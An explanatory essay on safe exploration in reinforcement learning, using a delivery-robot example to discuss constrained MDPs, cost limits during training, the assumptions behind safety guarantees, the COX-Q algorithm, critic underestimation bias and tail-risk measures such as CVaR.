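# Why Reinforcement Learning Needs Safety Guarantees Before It Explores in the Real World

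## Exploration, cost limits and safety guarantees

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and comes to favour the actions that earned more. The method has produced programs that play Go better than any human, and engineers have used it to control complex robots. Most of the successes came in simulators, where an agent can fail repeatedly without causing damage. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei predicted that training would move into the real world wherever simulators proved too crude, above all for systems that deal with people. Real-world training raises the problem of safe exploration, which is how an agent can learn by trial and error when some of the actions it might try would do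 harm.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments for safe exploration, gave the example of a factory robot arm that flails at the start of training because it has not yet learned what to do. A barrier around the arm can protect people nearby, but this doesn't work for a robot that has to move among people to do its job.

### A delivery robot with a cost limit

A robot that carries parcels through an office building might use a slow route along a service corridor. Its owners would like it to find a faster one, which probably means crossing the lobby.

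The state is all the information the robot uses to choose an action: its position, its speed, and its sensors' estimates of where nearby people are. An action is a steering and speed command. A policy is the rule by which the robot picks an action in each state. An episode is one delivery, from loading bay to door. The reward is higher the sooner the parcel arrives. Cost is a separate number that measures what the owners want to limit. In this example, the robot incurs a cost of 1 for every second in which it comes within half a metre of a person.

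The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the standard model of safe reinforcement learning, puts these pieces together. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, plus chance.) The task is to find the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le d$$

where r_t and c_t are the reward and cost at step t, the sums run over one episode, and 𝔼 is the average over everything left to chance, such as who happens to be in the lobby. The cost limit d is a number that a person chooses. With d = 2, the average delivery may include two seconds at close quarters.

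Subtracting a fixed penalty for closeness from the reward may not prevent unsafe behaviour. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. In the constrained version, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it. Many algorithms do this by maximising reward minus λ times the excess of cost over the limit d, and raising λ while the estimated cost is too high.

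The adjustment is a search procedure, and it can fail. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) points out that with neural networks, the adjustment does not guarantee that even the average cost stays within d, and that single episodes can far exceed d even when the average does not. The framework also allows stricter conditions, such as a limit that applies in every state or a cap on the probability that total cost passes some level.

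### Learning means acting before the evidence exists

The robot has data from the service corridor but none from the lobby at half past twelve, so its predictions about the lobby are extrapolations. It can find out whether they are right only by going there. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats every interaction with a partly unknown system as exploratory, because the consequences of any action in it are uncertain.

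Policy updates create a less obvious difficulty. After a batch of deliveries, the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters, which produces a new policy with no track record. Suppose the old policy kept the robot close to the left-hand wall and the new one makes it cut the corner by the lifts. The robot will now encounter people stepping out of the lifts, which never happened under the old policy.

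Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) set out the mathematics behind this in *SHAPO*. The true change in performance from one policy to the next depends on the states the new policy will visit, but the algorithm has data only from states the old policy visited. It therefore estimates the change from the old data, with a possible error that grows with the distance between the two policies. Small updates keep that error small, but the old policy's record is still not evidence about the new one. Each new policy remains unvalidated until somebody gathers evidence about it in the setting where it will run.

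A training run therefore produces a sequence of policies, π₀, π₁, …. The usual CMDP formulation evaluates only the last policy, although the people in the lobby encounter all of them. Mani and colleagues define the total cost of training as the sum of the expected costs of every policy in the sequence, and they make reducing that sum the main aim of safe exploration.

Training cost, which the agent incurs while it collects data, is easy to confuse with test cost, which the learned policy incurs when someone evaluates it afterwards. A robot can have a low test cost even if its training cost was very high in the first month.

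Ray and colleagues proposed tracking training cost with a cost rate, the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. Multiplying this rate by the average episode length gives the average cost per training episode, which can be compared with d. They conceded that a long run can average away a bad start, and that a run that swings between safe and dangerous can score the same as a steady one. In the delivery example, if the first 100 trips cost 20 each and the next 900 cost nothing, the average over all 1,000 is exactly 2, so the run meets the limit even though each of the first 100 trips cost ten times that limit.

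*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) allows an agent to perform poorly while it learns but requires it to satisfy the safety constraint in every episode. Most work on safe exploration now sets the same requirement.

The gap between training cost and test cost depends partly on the kind of algorithm. An on-policy algorithm learns only from what the current policy has just done, so the policy that drives the robot is also the policy in training. An off-policy algorithm can also learn from other behaviour, such as last month's logs. It can even use one policy to drive the robot and deliberately try unfamiliar actions while it trains a separate policy for later use. Reusing data reduces the number of deliveries needed for training, and with it the opportunities for harm. But the policy in training may stay within the cost limit while the exploration policy exceeds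 it.

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, apply the cost limit d during both data collection and testing. They write that on-policy methods naturally satisfy both requirements, while off-policy methods do not. This overstates the safety of on-policy methods. On-policy learning does constrain the policy that acts, but Mani and colleagues describe such algorithms as starting with a random policy, and nothing keeps a random policy under the limit.

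### Measured cost, expected cost and harm

Suppose the robot's log shows an average cost of 1.6 over 200 deliveries, against a limit of 2. The owners might then make any of three claims:

- The measured cost stayed below d.
- The true expected cost is below d.
- No harmful event will occur.

The log shows only that measured cost stayed below the limit. Expected cost is defined for a particular policy in a particular environment. The log is a finite sample of deliveries made under many successive policies, and the measured costs may have been low by chance. If the algorithm updated the robot's policy yesterday, only the last few entries come from the policy now in use.

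Even if the owners somehow knew that the expected cost was within the limit of d = 2, they could conclude only a little about harm. Because cost is never negative, Markov's inequality says that the probability that a delivery has a cost of k or more is at most d/k. For k = 40, this bound is 2/40, or 5%, so one delivery in twenty could involve forty seconds at close quarters while the expected cost stayed within the limit.

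The cost function may also fail to measure the harm that matters. With the cost defined above, a collision that breaks somebody's wrist and a near pass that nobody notices both count as 1. Ray and colleagues discussed the broader objection that constrained learning only moves the problem from designing rewards to designing costs. They answered that people can teach an agent a cost function through examples and judgements, as they already do with reward functions, and that a rule like "do not hit anyone" carries over from task to task better than a reward does. This is plausible, but somebody still has to check that the cost function captures the harm.

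### The four parts of a guarantee

A safety guarantee is a proved statement that, under given assumptions, a condition holds with a given probability over a given period. If any of these four parts is missing, the guarantee tells the robot's owners very little. Two theorems from 2026 show how much the parts can differ. One is by Vignola and colleagues, and the other is by Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, who had in mind a Mars rover with little computing power exploring unfamiliar ground.

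| | Murali and colleagues | Vignola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Every state the agent visits has a safety score at or above a threshold | The expected total cost of the policy is at most d |
| Probability | At least 1 − δ, where the designer picks δ | At least 1 − 2δ |
| Period | Every time step, during learning and after | Every episode, and the final policy |
| Assumptions | A finite map and known effects of each action; a starting area known to be safe; limited measurement noise; a known bound on how sharply safety changes from place to place | Gaussian noise; a known bound on how far the real system departs from a prior model; at least one policy that is safe under every system the prior model allows |

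Both papers describe their methods as safe throughout learning with high probability. But Murali and colleagues' theorem applies to every state, which comes close to "no harmful event" as long as the score captures harm, while Vignola and colleagues' theorem applies to expected cost.

The period a guarantee covers matters as much as the condition it sets. Murali and colleagues object that most earlier proofs apply only once learning has converged, or rule out violations only in expectation. A guarantee that starts at convergence would not cover the delivery robot during any lunch hour before then. The probability in both theorems applies to the whole run, not to each step separately. A method that was safe with probability 0.999 at each step, independently, would get through 1,000 steps without a violation only about 37% of the time.

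Suppose the safety score is the free width left for a passer-by beside the robot, and the threshold is 1.2 metres. At one spot, the robot has established that the width is at least 1.8 metres. The designer has assumed that the width never changes by more than 0.2 metres per metre travelled (a bound called a Lipschitz constant). Within 3 metres of the spot, then, the width must be at least 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2 metres, so the algorithm certifies that area as safe without having seen it. Murali and colleagues also require that the agent be able to reach each new place through certified ones and get back. In this way, the certified area grows outwards from the safe start.

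Suppose the true bound is 0.4. The width 3 metres away could then be 0.6 metres, half the safe width, and the robot would still drive there because its safety proof is valid under the assumed bound. A doorway violates both bounds because the corridor narrows all at once. The theorem is still correct, but it does not apply to a building where its assumption is false.

### When nobody can check the assumptions

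This is the core of the opposing view, and some of the strongest statements of it come from researchers who want the proofs to work. Many guarantees, including that of Vignola and colleagues, need a known upper bound on the "RKHS norm" of an unknown function, which measures how complicated the function is relative to a family of functions the designer has picked. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, report that engineers rarely have such a bound, that reasonable prior knowledge does not in general supply one, and that the rules of thumb they use instead invalidate every safety guarantee that depends on it. Measurements alone cannot supply the bound either, because a function can look simple at every sampled point and spike in between, so a finite set of measurements yields only a lower bound on the norm.

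Measurements have the advantage that nobody has to guess a norm to obtain them. The robot's log comes from the actual lobby, with its actual people and slippery tiles. Even researchers who prove guarantees rely on such evidence where their theorems do not apply. Vignola and colleagues proved their theorem for Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach an uncertainty to each prediction. On a remote-controlled race car, they ran a version with neural networks, which the theorem does not cover. They measured its safety instead, and report that the car stayed safe throughout, averaged over three runs.

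*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) argues that safety should depend only on assumptions that users can verify and interpret, and proposes a Lipschitz bound in place of the norm. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) counters that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm. It instead over-estimates the norm from data and gives a safety proof for the resulting algorithm. Wenzel and colleagues infer the norm from how quickly an approximation improves as the data grow denser. Their method needs noise-free measurements and safe access to the function beforehand, neither of which the delivery robot has.

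Measurement also has a serious gap during exploration, because a log covers only policies that have already run. The owners can measure the cost of the robot's first trip across the lobby only by letting it make the trip. They can reduce the risk with a cautious fallback policy that takes over when safety is in doubt, or with a safety filter that corrects each command before it reaches the wheels, but then they need grounds to trust the fallback or the filter. Vignola and colleagues state that without some assumption about the unknown system, nobody can certify any policy as safe. Relying on the log also assumes that the new policy and conditions in the lobby will resemble the old ones. Eight cases, from simulated driving to hospital treatment and the training of language models, test both views.

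## COX-Q, an algorithm that controls average cost during training

COX-Q (Constrained Optimistic eXploration Q-learning) is an off-policy algorithm that aims to keep the average cost of data collection at or below the limit d while an agent explores. Li and colleagues developed it to control this cost while keeping the data efficiency of off-policy learning. They do not prove a bound on the cost the agent actually incurs, and their evidence consists only of costs measured in simulators.

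### Optimistic exploration

COX-Q picks exploratory actions using critics, which are neural networks that predict either the total future reward or the total future cost of an action. Li and colleagues trained five of each kind. Within each group of five, the predictions tend to be similar for situations that are common in the data and to differ for unfamiliar ones, so their spread is a rough measure of uncertainty.

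Suppose the delivery robot can pass a group of people on the left or on the right. The reward critics give the left an average of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the right an average of 9 with a standard deviation of 3. An algorithm that used only the averages would choose the left every time and might never learn whether the right is better. An optimistic algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty. With a bonus of one standard deviation, the left scores 11 and the right 12, so the robot tries the right. If the right turns out to be slow, the new data lower its score.

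Steering and speed vary continuously, so the robot cannot simply compare two options. Its policy gives a bell-shaped distribution of actions in each state, centred on a mean action μ_T. Ciosek, Vuong and colleagues (2019), in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, proposed moving that mean towards higher optimistic reward:

$$\mu_E = \mu_T + \eta\,\Sigma_T\, g$$

Here g is the direction in which the optimistic reward estimate rises fastest, Σ_T describes how much the policy's actions already vary, and η is the step length. The algorithm uses the shifted policy only to collect data and keeps training the original one. A cap on the difference between the two policies' action distributions limits η.

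This formula has no cost term. The lobby at lunchtime is unfamiliar and might be a fast route, so optimism about reward would steer the robot into it.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) added cost critics to the method and called the result ORAC. ORAC shifts actions towards high reward and low cost. It is optimistic about both, so uncertainty lowers its estimate of cost. This optimism can help because an agent that explores too little may not find the safe option, as one of the paper's experiments shows. In a simulated maze with a cost limit of 5, a long route always cost 4, while a short route cost 2, or 20 when a guard was present. The guard appeared in 15% of episodes. ORAC learned to take the long route in all ten training runs, but an older, more cautious algorithm did so in only six. McCarthy and colleagues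 think the older algorithm overestimated the cost of the long route because it had barely tried it. They also state that ORAC "does not guarantee safe exploration" and is designed to produce safe policies at deployment.

### Choosing a direction and a step

Li and colleagues wanted to keep the benefits of optimism while limiting the resulting cost during training. COX-Q changes both the direction g and the step length η.

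In the paper's main text, COX-Q follows the reward direction alone if the predicted cost is within the limit. The pseudocode in the appendix differs, and still subtracts the cost direction multiplied by λ, the adjustable penalty from the previous section. Above the limit, COX-Q starts from the reward direction minus λ times the cost direction. If moving that way would raise predicted cost or lower predicted reward, the two aims conflict, and COX-Q uses the closest direction that does neither.

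For example, suppose the robot's action has two parts, its speed and how far it steers away from people. Reward rises with speed only, so its direction is (4, 0). Cost rises with speed and falls with distance, so its direction is (1, −1). With λ = 1 and equal variation in both parts of the action, the combined direction is (4, 0) − (1, −1) = (3, 1). Moving that way raises predicted cost at a rate of 3×1 + 1×(−1) = 2, because the reward term outweighs the cost penalty. Removing the part of the direction that raises cost leaves (2, 2). The robot then speeds up less and gives people more room than it would have, predicted cost stays level, and predicted reward still rises.

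This check uses an optimistic estimate of cost, so a direction that passes it may still raise the critics' average prediction. The step length deals with that. Let r be the remaining room, which is d minus the average predicted cost, and let s be the rate at which that prediction rises along the chosen direction. The permitted step is

$$\eta^* = \begin{cases}\eta & \text{if } s<0\\ \min(\eta,\ r/s) & \text{if } s>0 \text{ and } r\ge 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

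In the navigation tasks described below, the cost limit is 10 per 400-step episode. The critics discount distant costs, so their predictions cover only about 40 steps, a tenth of an episode, and the limit on those predictions is about 1. Suppose the predicted cost is 0.7, which leaves r = 0.3, and each unit of movement adds s = 0.1. The predicted cost would reach the limit after 0.3/0.1 = 3 units. Li and colleagues set the maximum step to 6, so the rule gives min(6, 3) = 3. At a predicted cost of 0.2, the limit would allow 8 units, so the robot would take the full step of 6. At 1.1, the predicted cost would already be over the limit, so the step would be 0.

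When the step is zero, the robot keeps following the policy it has learned so far, including that policy's ordinary randomness, but without the extra push towards unfamiliar actions. If that policy itself exceeds the limit, the rule cannot bring it back under.

COX-Q also has a slower control, which compares d with the average cost in recent data and adjusts the maximum step accordingly. Because this control uses recorded costs instead of the critic's predictions, it can correct for a bad critic, but only after the agent has incurred those costs.

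### Why cost critics guess too low

Li and colleagues write that the step rule assumes the critics are accurate, especially the cost critics. If the critics are unreliable, which is most likely early in training, "the data-collection cost is not effectively controlled". In the example above, suppose the critics predicted a cost of 0.7 but the true cost was 1.2. The rule would still allow 3 units of movement, which could raise the true cost to 1.5, whereas with an accurate prediction the robot would not have taken the step.

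Cost critics also tend to underestimate cost, which is the more dangerous error. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 5, and the critic's estimate for each is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal chance. An algorithm that is trying to reduce cost picks the action with the lower estimate, which is 4 in three cases out of four and 6 in the fourth, for an average of 4.5. The critic's estimate for each action is unbiased, but selecting the lower one introduces a bias. The critic then uses these low estimates as training targets for earlier states, and the error accumulates.

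Reward critics have the opposite bias, but it matters less. Wu and colleagues point out that a reward estimate can be far off and still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly, whereas the algorithm has to compare a cost estimate with a fixed number, d. A small error can put the cost estimate on the wrong side of d and move the penalty λ the wrong way.

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, measured the bias in two well-known on-policy algorithms. They paused training at intervals, ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes to establish its true cost, and compared this with the critic's prediction. The critics consistently and substantially underestimated the cost across several environments. On-policy training therefore does not prevent the bias, although Wu and colleagues expect the bias to be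 worse for off-policy methods.

Both groups proposed remedies. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, CAL, adds a multiple of the spread among critics to their average cost prediction. Gao and colleagues keep a memory of unsafe states the agent has visited and add an artificial cost to any state that resembles them. This memory can't help until it contains an unsafe state, so it can't help the agent avoid the first one. CAL has a similar weakness. In a navigation task where costs were rare, Wu and colleagues found that even the raised estimate was not above the true cost early in training.

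COX-Q uses its own version of the remedy, with critics that each predict a range of possible outcomes. In the locomotion tasks described below, the algorithm discards some of the lowest cost predictions before it learns from the rest. In the navigation tasks, it keeps them all but updates the policy with a deliberately high estimate of cost. COX-Q pools the predictions of all five critics, which makes learning more stable but pushes the critics towards agreement. Li and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because in unfamiliar situations the critics may agree and all be wrong, so that the spread of their predictions understates the uncertainty.

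### Locomotion and navigation

The locomotion tests used four simulated robots, including a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. The robots earn reward for moving forward and incur a cost of 1 for each step above a speed threshold. Li and colleagues ran every method ten times, each with a different random seed. COX-Q's training cost settled near the limit and stayed there, most clearly in the middle and later parts of training, and its test cost soon fell almost to zero. Each of the other off-policy methods had higher training costs on at least one robot.

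The paper gives two values for the limit in these tests. The main text gives 5 per 1,000-step episode, while the appendix gives 25 in both its task description and its list of settings. A robot at the limit would break the speed threshold in 0.5% of steps under the first value and 2.5% under the second. The comparison between methods may hold either way, but the statement that training cost stayed near the limit implies a different rate of violations under each value.

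The cost in these tests is also a weak stand-in for harm. A fall ends the episode and stops the reward, but it adds nothing to the cost. None of the competing methods got the humanoid to walk fast enough to reach the speed threshold, so their training cost was almost zero. On a real humanoid, falls would probably cause most of the damage.

The navigation tests came from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks where a small robot must reach a goal, press a button or push an object while avoiding hazards. COX-Q's training and test costs both ended below the limit of 10, and on the three hardest tasks it earned clearly more reward than the other off-policy methods. Early in training, though, the critics underestimated cost, and COX-Q exceeded the limit in both data collection and tests. The on-policy methods stayed within the limit but earned far less reward.

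To find out which part of the algorithm was responsible, Li and colleagues ran versions of it without the cost-controlled exploration. On the locomotion tasks, optimistic exploration raised training cost, and COX-Q's rules kept the increase within the limit. The rules made almost no difference on the navigation tasks. Reward and cost directions conflicted there in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps, and the policy was over the limit from the start, so the rules had already cut the exploratory steps short. Li and colleagues conclude that where costs are rare, the main bottleneck is underestimation by the critics rather than the method of exploration. This finding matters outside the simulator because serious accidents are also rare.

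### Simulated driving

The driving tests used SMARTS, a traffic simulator in which surrounding vehicles react to the agent's vehicle. The three scenarios were overtaking a slow vehicle on a two-lane highway and turning left across traffic at an intersection and at a T-junction, both without traffic lights. The agent chose an acceleration and a steering rate every 0.25 seconds. A collision, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side incurred a cost of 10 and ended the episode. Li and colleagues had tried assigning a higher cost to collisions than to leaving the road, but the agent learned to drive off the road to avoid the higher cost.

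The researchers trained each method with a single seed for 512,000 steps in each scenario, then ran the learned policy 2,000 times. The table gives collisions and off-road events together, and lists the scenarios in the order overtaking, intersection, T-junction. A timeout is a run in which the vehicle failed to reach its goal within 60 seconds.

| Method | Events during training | Events in 2,000 test runs | Timeouts in tests |
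|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID (on-policy) | 3,697 / 4,969 / 5,513 | 427 / 205 / 286 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| SACLag (off-policy, penalty λ only) | 1,570 / 1,755 / 1,965 | 196 / 35 / 57 | 2 / 0 / 0 |
| CAL | 1,544 / 739 / 1,675 | 193 / 24 / 36 | 1 / 1 / 17 |
| ORAC, modified | 3,215 / 3,589 / 3,837 | 100 / 19 / 33 | 887 / 12 / 86 |
| COX-Q | 1,665 / 1,123 / 1,794 | 103 / 14 / 21 | 0 / 0 / 5 |

The training counts leave out the first 5,120 steps, when the policy was least trained. If the remaining 506,880 steps are the total across all 128 parallel simulators, they amount to about 35 hours of driving. On that assumption, COX-Q collided or left the road about once every 76 seconds while learning to overtake, every 113 seconds at the intersection and every 71 seconds at the T-junction.

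Li and colleagues set the cost limit at 0.01 per episode, which allows roughly one event in 1,000 episodes at a cost of 10 per event. They expected the vehicle to exceed this limit throughout training. They chose it to make reward and cost conflict as often as possible, so that the experiment would be a hard test of their method for resolving those conflicts. They also switched off the slower control on step length, because with a limit this low it would have stopped exploration entirely. The counts therefore don't show that COX-Q fails to meet achievable limits.

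The fairest comparison is with ORAC, because the version tested differed from COX-Q mainly in how it explored. Li and colleagues had no access to ORAC's code and could not get their own version to run stably on this task, so they rebuilt it with COX-Q's critics. COX-Q had 48% to 69% fewer events during training and rarely timed out in tests, whereas ORAC timed out in 887 of 2,000 overtaking runs. This is good evidence that considering cost when choosing the direction and length of an exploratory step reduces harm during data collection.

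CAL, which has no optimistic exploration, had fewer events than COX-Q during training in all three scenarios, with 7% fewer in two of them and 34% fewer at the intersection. In tests after training, COX-Q had over 40% fewer events than CAL. These figures suggest that exploration led to a safer final policy but caused more accidents during training. Such accidents do negligible harm in a simulator, but on a road they would hurt people nearby.

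Two details weaken the comparison with CAL. Each method had only one run, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. Li and colleagues also judged that many learning updates per step would make CAL too cautious when costs are rare, so they used one update per step instead of the 20 used by Wu and colleagues. A more cautious CAL might have had fewer accidents in training and learned less.

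The on-policy method had by far the most training events, which is another reason to doubt that such methods naturally stay within the limit.

### A first run on a real road

In simulation, COX-Q causes less harm while gathering data than ORAC-style exploration does, and it often ends with a better policy. But a company planning a first run on a real road also needs to know how often its vehicle will hit something on that road, starting with the first minute. The simulated results are not reassuring, since even after training, COX-Q's vehicle collided or left the road in 103 of 2,000 overtaking runs, or about 5%. Li and colleagues attribute the poor overtaking results of all the methods to the simulator, in which other vehicles change lanes instantly and without signalling.

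Li and colleagues prove that their rule gives the longest step that keeps predicted cost within the limit, wherever such a step exists. The proof covers only the critics' predictions, so it doesn't give a probability that the true cost stays below d or a period over which it would.

Training in the simulator first, then going onto the road with a competent policy and trained critics, would avoid the worst of the early phase. But the critics would have learned to predict cost from simulated traffic, including those instant lane changes, so they would be least accurate in real traffic wherever the simulator is wrong. Li and colleagues suggest two other ways to improve cost control in the early phase, though they tested neither. One is reachability analysis, which works out in advance which states a system can get into. The other is to learn a model of the environment and use it to predict consequences.

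Algorithms of this family have already run outside simulators, in settings where mistakes cost only money. Wu and colleagues tested CAL for four weeks on an advertising platform that bids for slots on behalf of 47,244 advertisers, with a constraint on each advertiser's return on investment. The platform updated the policy once a week and kept it fixed in between. CAL violated the constraint 18.2% of the time in the third week and 17.3% in the fourth, the lowest rates of the five methods. An advertising business can accept such rates and compensate the customers who lost out.

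*COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026), later work by the same group, concentrates on the critics. Errors in predicted reward and predicted safety are often related, and an algorithm that is pessimistic about each separately may become so cautious that it learns little. COP-Q stays fully pessimistic about safety but uses the relationship between the two errors to be less pessimistic about reward. In simulated tests of the final policies, its humanoid fell in an average of 31 of 1,000 episodes, compared with more than 900 for each of the three alternatives.

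To get that result, Li, Zanger and colleagues had to include forward speed in the safety signal. When the signal recorded only whether the robot had fallen, training became unstable for the hopper and the humanoid, and COP-Q was no safer than a simpler method. The critics were trained on so few failures that their predictions barely differed, so the algorithm had almost no basis for estimating uncertainty. A collision signal on a real road would also be almost all 0s, with an occasional 1.

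## Rare costly episodes that an average hides

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still occasionally do serious harm. Suppose the limit d is 25 per episode, and a policy costs 0 in 98% of episodes and 1,000 in the other 2%. Its expected cost is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, so it passes, even though its worst episodes cost forty times the limit. COX-Q's average training cost settled near its limit in some tests, but the average alone can't rule out rare episodes with very high costs.

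Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a common measure of how bad the worst outcomes are. It is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F_C^{-1}(u)\,du$$

Here C is the cost of an episode, and F_C⁻¹(u) is the cost that a share u of episodes does not exceed. With α = 0.1 and 100 episodes, the estimate of CVaR is the average of the ten highest costs. In the example, the worst tenth consists of the 2% of episodes that cost 1,000 and another 8% that cost nothing. CVaR is therefore (2 × 1,000 + 8 × 0)/10 = 200, eight times the limit.

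Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe if its average cost over the worst tenth of episodes is at or below the limit d. This is stricter than limiting the mean cost over all episodes, but it still allows single episodes above the limit. For instance, if the worst tenth consists of nine episodes at 20 and one at 70, its average is 25, so the policy meets a limit of 25.

### How large the tails are

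In an October 2026 study, Tetteh and Fleming tested five widely used algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, which also supplied COX-Q's navigation tests. The robot has to reach a goal in PointGoal1 and the harder PointGoal2, and press buttons in PointButton1. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps. All five algorithms try to keep expected cost within d, set here to 25, and the three with "Lagrangian" in their names do so with the adjustable penalty λ. The researchers ran each final policy for 100 episodes, with a new layout every time. Each row of the table averages results over one to four training runs.

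| Algorithm | Task | Return | Mean cost | CVaR (worst 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
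| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

None of these results is tail-safe, since the worst tenth of episodes had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. But only CPO stayed within the limit on average, and it earned about a ninth of the best return on that task. The others exceeded the limit on average too, so mean cost alone would have been enough to reject them.

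The paper has two more cases where the average hides rare costly episodes, both from a task where the robot pushes an object. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a CVaR of 76, and a method called OQ-SAC had a mean of 20 and a CVaR of 204. Both earned almost no reward, so in these experiments the policies that looked safe on average were ones that barely did the task.

These are all test costs, and Tetteh and Fleming switched off the random variation in the policies' actions for the evaluation. A robot still learning, with random actions and a partly trained policy, would probably have done worse.

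### When training could control the tail

The obvious remedy is a stricter constraint. Tetteh and Fleming examined 38 archived training runs, each with a single seed, from four families of constraint:

- In 13 runs, a critic predicted whether the agent was heading for a violation, and in some of them the agent pursued reward only where the critic expected none.
- In 4 runs, the agent could observe how much of its cost budget was left, and it received a penalty instead of reward once the budget was gone.
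- In 12 runs, the penalty λ rose or fell with the size of the tail in the ten most recent training episodes.
- In 9 runs, the critic predicted a range of possible future costs for each action, and the policy paid a penalty based on the worst of them.

None of the families solved the problem. As the constraints tightened, return fell towards zero while CVaR on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. None of the 17 configurations with full post-training measurements on that task, including one with no constraint, was tail-safe. On PointButton1, the two families tested had CVaR between 200 and 420 and return near zero, however tight the constraint.

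The results were much better for simulated walking and running robots with a speed threshold, as in COX-Q's locomotion tests. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 308 and a CVaR of 597. OQ-SAC, which Tetteh and Fleming adapted from the optimistic method ORAC, reduced both to zero and had a return of 2,868, compared with SAC-Lagrangian's 3,255. OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run on three of the four robots, and in four of five runs on the fourth.

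On two of the robots, OQ-SAC remained tail-safe when the researchers removed either its optimistic exploration or its focus on the worst predicted costs. Even SAC-Lagrangian became tail-safe on HalfCheetah when they trained it to a cost limit of 10 and judged it against 25, but they tried this with only one seed, and its return fell to 1,693.

Tetteh and Fleming link the difference to how often an episode can be both safe and productive. A runner can stay just below the speed threshold and still earn most of the reward. All of OQ-SAC's HalfCheetah episodes stayed within the limit, but only 7% of its PointButton1 episodes did. One explanation they offer for the failures on PointGoal1 is that the hazards lie where the robot has to go, so a penalty that keeps it away from hazards also keeps it from the goal. A delivery robot in a crowded lobby has the same problem.

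The evidence for this explanation is limited, because the tasks with a controllable tail were all locomotion tasks and the rest were all navigation tasks, which differ from locomotion in many other ways. Tetteh and Fleming tried to separate the causes by varying the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one training run for each number. CVaR was 40.9 with one hazard, 82.3 with four, 176.9 with eight and 397.2 with sixteen, so even the easiest version was not tail-safe.

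The run with two hazards didn't fit the trend, but it shows how a few high-cost episodes can go unnoticed. The policy stayed within the limit in 94 of 100 episodes, yet its CVaR, the mean cost of the ten worst episodes, was 116.2, which gives a total of 1,162. The four of those episodes that were within the limit can have contributed at most 100, so the other six averaged at least 177.

### What a test without failures rules out

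A test can reveal rare bad episodes only if it happens to include some. The policy in the opening example goes wrong in 2% of episodes, so the probability that 100 test episodes include no bad ones is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. In that case, the measured mean and CVaR are both zero.

A clean test still puts a bound on the failure rate. If a policy fails in a share p of episodes, independently each time, the probability of n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to reject any value of p that would have made the clean result less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

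$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation holds for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 clean episodes, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. The tester needs 149 clean episodes to rule out a rate of 2%.

The "95% confidence" in such a bound means that the procedure, used over many tests, will give a bound below the true failure rate at most 5% of the time. The bound covers only how often failures happen, not how severe they are, so a tester who wants to limit expected harm needs a separate argument about how much harm the worst failure could do.

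### Five hundred policies in one training run

A learning agent rarely keeps the same policy for 149 episodes. Suppose it updates its policy after every ten. If all ten episodes pass without a failure, the policy that produced them could still have a failure rate of up to 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%, at 95% confidence. The update then replaces that policy with an untested one.

The chance of error in the bounds also adds up over a training run. If the agent goes through 500 policies and each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, as many as 25 could be wrong on average. To be 95% confident in all 500 at once, the tester can use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error probability by the number of policies and gives each bound 0.05/500 = 0.0001. Ten clean episodes then can't rule out a failure rate as high as 60%. Ruling out a rate of 2% takes 456 clean episodes for each policy,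 or 228,000 for the run. At 1,000 steps per episode, this is 228 times the experience that most of Tetteh and Fleming's agents had in their entire training.

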